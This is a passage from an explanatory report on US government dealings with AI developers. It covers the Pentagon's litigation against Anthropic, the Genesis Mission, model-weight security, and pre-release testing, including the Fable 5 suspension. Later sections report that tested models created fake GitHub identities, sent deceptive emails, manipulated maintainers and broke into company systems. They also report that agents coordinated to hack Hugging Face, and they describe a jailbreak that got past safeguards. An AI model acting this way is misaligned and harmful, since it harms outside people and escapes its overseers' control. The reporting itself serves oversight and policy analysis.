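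Rival developers accepted the department's terms. xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses for classified work. Hours after the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal that allowed all lawful purposes. OpenAI's published terms barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and it kept control of its technical safeguards.

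Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, but the two companies' weapons terms do differ in substance. OpenAI's clause forbids what the rules already forbade, whereas Anthropic's would have applied even where the rules allowed an autonomous strike. On surveillance, the companies' positions ended up closer than the public dispute suggested.

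More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the Pentagon's measures. Anthropic estimated that the measures, in full force, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the $200 million ceiling on its defence award. The government had a great deal of power over Anthropic, mainly because of its power over thousands of military contractors rather than its own spending.

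### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to fight the two designations in different courts. The laws behind them look alike, but a few words turned out to matter.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
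| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, and did not consider a company that argues openly over contract terms an adversary. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It dropped this argument once it was clear that the company lacked the access to do this, and said instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could try the same thing, and that the department tests new versions and decides when to install them. The government also conceded that Claude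 was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The department had broken its own procedures too. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less severe measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his letters didn't discuss any. The rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because of the company's hostility in the press. The department had worked under the same restrictions for two years, and in that time had cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude. Government lawyers answered that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. That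 may be true of a decision to stop buying Claude, but it is much harder to believe of Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings, for which the government admitted it had no legal basis. According to Wiley, the government's lawyers had said at a hearing in March that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing military software.

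Lin set aside the designation and blocked Hegseth's order and Trump's government-wide ban, but she left the department free to choose another supplier. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion notes that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over an overseas operation had then left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority thought this was ample support for the exclusion.

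Most of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had backed Anthropic in court and dislikes the ruling. On this reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk without having a bad motive, and the judges said they had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Anthropic's inability to access a model already in use did not reassure them, because the Pentagon would eventually need a newer model and Anthropic's training would shape it.

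The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Both readings of the statutes can therefore be right. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because both concern decisions Hegseth made on the same day about the same company.

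Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Kevin Frazier similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

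Henderson's reading seems better. If "manipulate" covers any control over how a product behaves, it covers every developer that trains a model to refuse anything, including those that signed the Pentagon's clause, since signing doesn't undo the training. Anthropic stood out because it refused to sign, which is hard to describe as manipulating software.

The majority is more persuasive on the practical problem. Military contractors had built Claude into their own products, and the department would have had to examine each use separately. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, but the rule she quoted restricts subcontracts with excluded firms except for commercial off-the-shelf products, and the ordinary version of Claude may well count as one.

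On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, saying the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a running record of the litigation.

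For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but civilian agencies may use it, and GSA began offering it again in April after Lin's first order. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The government was thus reportedly adopting an Anthropic model for very sensitive work while telling a court that it couldn't trust the company.

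### A standard clause for civilian agencies

The Pentagon pressed its demand on developers contract by contract. GSA can do something similar for civilian agencies by writing a standard clause into the contracts it manages. The first draft of that clause, in March 2026, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have barred the system from refusing work on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor could hardly have enforced a usage policy like Anthropic's under those terms.

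GSA published a revised draft of its AI data safeguarding clause in June and took comments until 3 August (Edwards, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*, 2026). Contractors thought it better than the first draft but wanted more changes (Robles, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, 2026). Their concerns went beyond use rights. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected that the clause might exclude open-source AI, and they disliked its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

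GSA issued the clause around 1 October as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from the normal purchasing regulations before completing a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that officials could use the clause immediately, while *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave 19 October as its effective date. GSA had accepted some of the changes that industry groups requested. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that some of the relieved commenters still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

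A standard clause saves each agency from arguing over every company's policy, and it lets outsiders see the terms and object to them. It also gives GSA considerable influence over the market. Large developers can have lawyers comment on a draft, but a small firm selling one AI tool to one agency will generally have to accept the clause as written. GSA can also replace a deviation more easily than Congress can amend a law, so a future administration could loosen or tighten the terms fairly quickly.

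### Who should decide

The Pentagon's first argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company for a bad decision about a war. War also produces situations that no contract foresees, and an officer who needs an answer in minutes can't wait for two sets of lawyers to agree on what counts as mass surveillance. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. Lin saw this as an offer to relax the restrictions, but a commander could understandably see it as a demand for a veto.

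The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because each may forbid slightly different things and an officer planning a joint operation has to know every list. The appeals court majority in Washington worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty, but he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

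Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier is free to refuse work and may know its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. Suppose a helicopter maker tells an army that its aircraft isn't safe above 5,000 metres and declines to sell it for mountain rescue. The army may think the maker too cautious and buy from someone else, but it would be strange to call the maker an enemy. Amodei largely made this kind of argument against autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that today's models weren't reliable enough for such weapons.

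His case against mass surveillance depends less on engineering. Anthropic has no special authority to decide how much a government should know about its citizens, and many people would object if a company they disliked made the same sort of decision. A private restriction is also fragile. The company or its new owners can drop it, or a rival can sell the government what the first company wouldn't, and the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours.

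These positions conflict less than the two sides' language suggests. If elected officials must control their tools, they need the power to reject a tool that comes with unacceptable conditions. Anthropic never disputed that power, and Lin expressly preserved it. But the need for control doesn't justify punishing the supplier's dealings with everybody else. Doing so could leave the government worse informed, because engineers who have seen a company lose billions after describing a model's limits have good reason to keep quiet about the next model's limits. A brief from 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the Pentagon's measures would discourage experts from debating the risks openly.

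Accountability also depends on who decides what "lawful" means. A department's own lawyers usually decide first, often in secret, and a court may not consider the question for years, if ever. Elected officials' control is therefore weaker in the short run than the Pentagon's argument implies, but still stronger than the public's control over Anthropic.

### What contracts leave to legislation

Under contract law, the department and the supplier may each refuse the other's terms, and if they agree, each can hold the other to the text. But a supplier will struggle to police a restriction on use when it can't see the use. In Anthropic's case, the companies running the platforms had accepted the usage policy, so a complaint would probably have started with them. Even a supplier that proved a breach by the government could usually expect money, not a court order halting a military programme.

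A contract binds only its signatories, so Anthropic's restrictions did not prevent the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purpose or building its own. Americans who might be under surveillance are not parties to the contract and may never learn its terms.

Only legislation can limit a use of AI regardless of which company supplies the model. Congress could, for example, require a human decision before any AI-directed strike. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

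An "all lawful uses" clause leaves broad room for surveillance. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records, collects public posts and holds some old travel files. A clerk couldn't combine them into a profile of every resident of a city, but a model might do it over a weekend. If no statute forbids combining them, the contract permits it, even though lawmakers may never have decided whether it should be allowed.

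Congress could also decide how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its contract terms. It wrote the 2018 law to address threats to the supply chain, and the judges in Washington split over whether an open refusal counts as such a threat. An amendment could settle that question. It could also require the department to try an ordinary change of supplier before using the law, with a longer transition for contractors that have built the rejected model into their own products.

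## Shared research, computing and security

On 8 October 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic and ten other companies would give AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy research programme. About two weeks earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The Genesis Mission is the main American example of a partnership in which both sides contribute resources, rather than one simply buying from the other. The government provides laboratories, data and grants, the companies provide models, chips and expertise, and both expect to use the results.

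### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers, scientific data and experimental equipment of its 17 national laboratories in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models on scientific data, and AI agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It will be hard to tell whether the mission succeeds, because there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity.

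*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) compares it to Apollo instead. Both earlier programmes had huge budgets, but the order provided no money and depended on funding from Congress. It gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The department also had to write standard partnership agreements and settle who would own inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. It must report on the partnerships to the president every year, but the order doesn't require it to publish the report.

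On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and several cloud companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called these "24 new research partnerships". *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes the signatories only as "interested in collaborating". Some already had projects with the department's laboratories, while others had only answered a request for information. One start-up, Radical AI, had no active project with the department but negotiated its own wording for the memorandum, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*.

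*Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a memorandum that sets up a way for OpenAI and the department to share information and discuss later agreements, which would define any projects. As described, the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to supply a model or the department to pay for one. More substantial cooperation had started earlier. OpenAI had put its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories, and more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories had tried frontier models on problems from their own fields.

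In February 2026 the department launched the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring these organisations together. It matches members with possible partners, promotes funding competitions, and runs working groups on subjects such as data standards and robotics. Three days later the department published its first 26 challenges, which range from planning the electricity grid to designing new materials.

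### Who pays and who supplies what

The first public money, $320 million in December 2025, went largely to the national laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Part of it paid for the American Science Cloud, which will host scientific data and models for researchers in and outside government. In March 2026 the department opened a $293 million competition, offering small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and large teams $6 million to $15 million over three years.

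Large teams had to include a private partner. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the first 278 awards included more companies than universities, laboratories or non-profit organisations. The 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The total is about four times the two rounds of public funding combined.

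The pledges probably cost the companies less than this suggests. A cloud company might spend $400,000 to provide donated computing time that saves a scientist $1 million, if the scientist would otherwise have bought it at the normal price. Credits can also attract future customers, since a laboratory that writes its software for one supplier's chips will find it expensive to switch. The department has tried to limit this by requiring products for the mission to work with different kinds of hardware.

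The laboratories supply resources that the companies would struggle to get elsewhere, such as particle accelerators, fusion researchers and eight decades of nuclear research records, many of which still need digitising. The two sides also build computers together. A Department of Energy presentation lists the Lux machine as a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia.

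By the mission's first anniversary, Lux was running and the department had chosen 297 projects involving 369 institutions. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) also reports 33 challenges and participation from 20 federal agencies. These figures describe activity more than scientific results, but it would be unfair to expect many results yet, because the department announced its first team projects in July 2026 and even the nine-month ones will mostly run into 2027. The team on one of the larger projects, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, plans to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours. If it works, engineers could check the benefit by comparing the forecasts with what happens on the grid.

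Funding is a weakness of the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said in June that it needed more research funding from Congress and a law to make it last. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) notes that critics find the administration's ambitions hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that in November Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

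### Who owns the data and models

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), the templates for its $293 million competition, cover ownership in detail. An "other transaction" is an agreement outside the usual rules for purchases and grants. The templates don't govern the December memoranda, and each team can negotiate its own version, but they show what the government was prepared to offer.

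Suppose a laboratory and a company adapt the company's general-purpose model to predict how reactor materials age, using the laboratory's records. Under the template, each side owns what it develops alone, and they jointly own what they develop together. For the adapted model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, the parties choose among three arrangements:

- Whoever does the adapting owns the new weights, subject to the licence on the original model.
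- The laboratory and the company own them jointly.
- The laboratory owns the model's architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the particular task.

The company keeps its original model in every case. The laboratory may use that model only for the project and needs a separate licence to use it afterwards. The laboratory could therefore own a share of the adapted weights but still need the company's permission to run the adapted model.

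The parties also choose who will put the model into service. If they choose the company, the department and the laboratory keep a permanent licence, but for two years after the project ends they can't distribute the project's unpublished data and models outside the government, except to support contractors under a confidentiality agreement. If they choose the department and the laboratory's operator, the company may use the model but not pass it on, except to support contractors. The parties can mark much of the project's material as protected for five years. For two years they also need the department's approval before giving unpublished material to foreign-owned organisations, although they may release it to the public.

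These agreements give the department much more control than a memorandum does. The department pays for a milestone only after accepting the work, and can end the agreement if the team misses a deadline. But it normally has ten business days to accept or reject what a team delivers. That may be enough for a report, but judging whether a new model is reliable could easily take longer, especially if the department has few specialists. Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack infrastructure, the laboratory and its partner must test it for dangerous uses, and the template leaves that testing to them.

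### What the public gets back

Public research has helped private AI companies before. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that Brookhaven began the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind later used the data bank to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape and helped win its creators a Nobel Prize. Google DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free, while a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to develop drugs commercially. The public paid for the data and received a very useful scientific tool, but has no automatic share in the drug profits.

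Genesis could produce similar outcomes with less openness. Its templates give a company the option to negotiate an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions the laboratory makes during their joint work. The company must pay reasonable compensation, but competitors whose taxes supported the research could be shut out. Developers can also benefit without a licence. The scientists who tried out frontier models gave them structured expert feedback for improving future systems, which is expensive to buy.

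The best reply is that the laboratories gain tools they couldn't build. The entire $320 million might not have paid for training a single leading model from scratch, and newer models would soon have surpassed it. The laboratories would also have had to recruit AI researchers, whose salaries government-funded employers can rarely match. Using commercial models lets them spend their money on the reactor data or the fusion experiment. The templates also require teams to offer the models they create to scientists outside the partnership through the American Science Cloud.

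This is a good argument for working with the companies, but it doesn't justify every term. A laboratory that reorganises its research around a company's model will be in a weak position to negotiate a new licence when the project ends. The department could reduce that risk by fixing a price for continued use at the start of the project, when the company still wants the laboratory's data.

### Britain's memorandum with OpenAI

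Britain has made similar agreements, though it has less to offer in return. On 21 July 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum whose main aims were to look for uses of AI in public services, explore investment in British data centres, and share technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

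The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it doesn't commit the government to buy anything. It leaves questions about who owns data and models to later agreements. Genesis offers companies a large network of laboratories and a stream of grants, whereas Britain mainly offered OpenAI possible customers, possible sites for data centres and the expertise of its testers. In October 2025, the Ministry of Justice decided to give ChatGPT to about 2,500 civil servants through a separate agreement.

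A memorandum can still be useful because it gives officials a contact at the company, and a company that ignores a public promise may lose some goodwill with a future customer. The main dangers are that the public mistakes the signing for an investment and that the company gains easier access to ministers than competitors that haven't signed.

### Protecting model weights

Foreign spies may want to steal frontier developers' models, which gives the developers another reason to work with governments. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, and can remove many of its safeguards.

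In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It sets out five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
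| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Level 5 security must withstand attackers who may recruit an employee, tamper with chips before delivery, or exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND's researchers judged that no developer could yet achieve this, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A company can't run a counterintelligence service or read classified reports about who is targeting it. Keeping weights on a few isolated machines makes them harder to steal, but a developer with millions of customers needs to run copies in many data centres.

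Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise argue that no company can handle attacks by states on its own. They drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first in importance, better sharing of threat information second, and joint public-private security work sixth. The government could also help vet staff and pay for protection that a company couldn't justify commercially.

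Nevo and Lahav worked on both reports, so the later one isn't fully independent support for RAND's earlier conclusion. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. The later report discloses this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias.

Public help can also make economic sense. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business but cost the country $20 billion through stronger cyberattacks. Spending $3 billion on a security programme to prevent the theft would be worthwhile for the country but not for the developer. The government could pay part of the bill or require the developer to pay all of it.

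Public help with security would still have drawbacks. Taxpayers would pay to protect a private company's most valuable property, and security vetting would give officials some say over whom the company employs. Governments also fail to protect their own secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, one of the agencies best placed to advise AI developers on security.

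The Genesis agreements do little about this problem, because they cover unclassified research and rely on ordinary federal security standards. A separate security partnership could require more of the developer. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers share information about their internal systems in exchange for energy and security, which would give the public something in return for its money. The government could also require a developer to reach an agreed security level before training its next model, and could have government specialists try to break in.

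## Government testing of models before release

A government can test a model before its release to learn what ordinary customers could do with it. The US government has done this since 2024 under voluntary agreements. In June 2026, however, it used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market, days after officials had reportedly tested one of them and approved it for launch.

### How a testing agreement works

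CAISI's agreements with leading American developers cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute.

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed, because testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses a task. Suppose testers give a model 50 hacking problems. The ordinary version refuses all but two, while a version without safeguards solves 40. Someone who steals the weights or finds a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, may get a model that solves 40, even though the ordinary version looks safe. Testers therefore need to measure both the model's abilities and how hard it is to defeat the safeguards.

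CAISI tests models for abilities that matter to national security, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Specialists from other agencies may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Some tests can run on classified systems. The public may learn nothing about the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, did not provide for public transparency.

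A bad test result has no automatic consequence. NIST's announcement mentions only "voluntary product improvements". If testers find that a model can hack into a bank, its developer may strengthen the safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. CAISI can advise against the launch but can't prevent it. Developers still have good reasons to listen, because government testers may know about threats from classified sources, and a company that ignored their warning would find that very hard to explain after an attack.

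### The American agreements

The Biden administration established the US testing body as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. The institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Trump administration later renamed it CAISI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

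On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson described the renegotiated agreements as updated memoranda of understanding, so they probably can't compel either company to hand over a model.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month over 21 months. Some were of advanced models that developers had not released, but the total appears to include tests of models already on the market. The announcement gives neither the length of the tests nor the number that found a serious problem.

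CAISI does this work on a budget of $10 million a year, a small fraction of what it costs to build one leading model, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

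The government needs in-house competence at least as much for testing models as it did for Apollo. CAISI's testers have to find out what a model can do mostly by experiment, and they may miss a dangerous ability because nobody thought of the right prompt.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain spends about eight times as much on its AI Security Institute, which also relies on developers' cooperation. The institute has disclosed at least one alarming result in some detail. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the institute's July cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which some customers could already use. The institute gave the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

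The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails, and manipulated people who maintain real software. The 19 actions came from a few connected patterns of behaviour. Researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

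The institute was partly responsible, because it had connected the models to the internet without enough monitoring to catch this early. It is now building stronger network controls and real-time monitoring. Private testers have made mistakes too. The security-testing company Irregular misconfigured a test, which gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model broke into another company's systems and changed them.

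Some dangers arise well before release. By August 2026 OpenAI had confirmed that its models, including an unreleased one, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating the unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and sharing partial exploits. A government test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent this, because the model was already running inside the company.

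### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026 the White House began planning a larger government role in reviewing AI models before release. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, a draft order proposed a 90-day review. Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he worried it could weaken America's lead in AI.

The 90-day review in the draft was probably voluntary, although The Next Web describes it as mandatory. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), published the day before Trump called off the signing, described a voluntary framework. Reuters was relaying a report by the news site The Information, whose sources knew about a White House briefing for the companies. That account is closer to the event than The Next Web's.

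Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also directed prosecutors to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers.

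Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

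The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model before everyone else. An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers had the same tool. Press reports often describe the government's access as coming 30 days before public release, but under the order's text it comes before the release to partners.

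Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This protection is weaker than it may seem, because it limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing broad powers over exports against Anthropic.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The order also relies on money that agencies already have. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models would make government systems a more attractive target for spies, which is a reasonable worry given that the NSA lost its own hacking tools a decade ago.

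Participation may also become less voluntary. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, expects that companies that stay out could face informal pressure as their competitors join. A foreign developer's own government, however, might object to the company giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that Commerce Department agencies had tested and approved Fable 5 days before its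 launch.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the company first. On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including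 Americans.

The Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to notify an individual company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. The department cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Applying them to the use of an AI model was new. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

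Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis for the order plausible. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, which customers never receive. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

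David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

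Anthropic had an interest in that result. But if it is right, the suspension hindered attackers very little, because they could get the same help from models the government had left on the market, and it hindered defenders more. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said that export controls were very poorly suited to the purpose, because allied governments were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence then.

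On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. They included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

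According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought much better of the original safeguards than the order implied.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to assign engineers to work with government testers. It offered computing power for government tests. That would greatly help an agency with a $10 million annual budget, but it would make the agency depend on a company it is supposed to examine.

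Neither the testing agreements nor export law gave the government a good way to decide whether to stop a release. CAISI could examine the models but had no power to block them. The Commerce Department did, but no published rule specified how dangerous a jailbreak had to be to justify doing so, or how much weight to give CAISI's tests. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set clear standards and a procedure. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

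### The limited release of GPT-5.6

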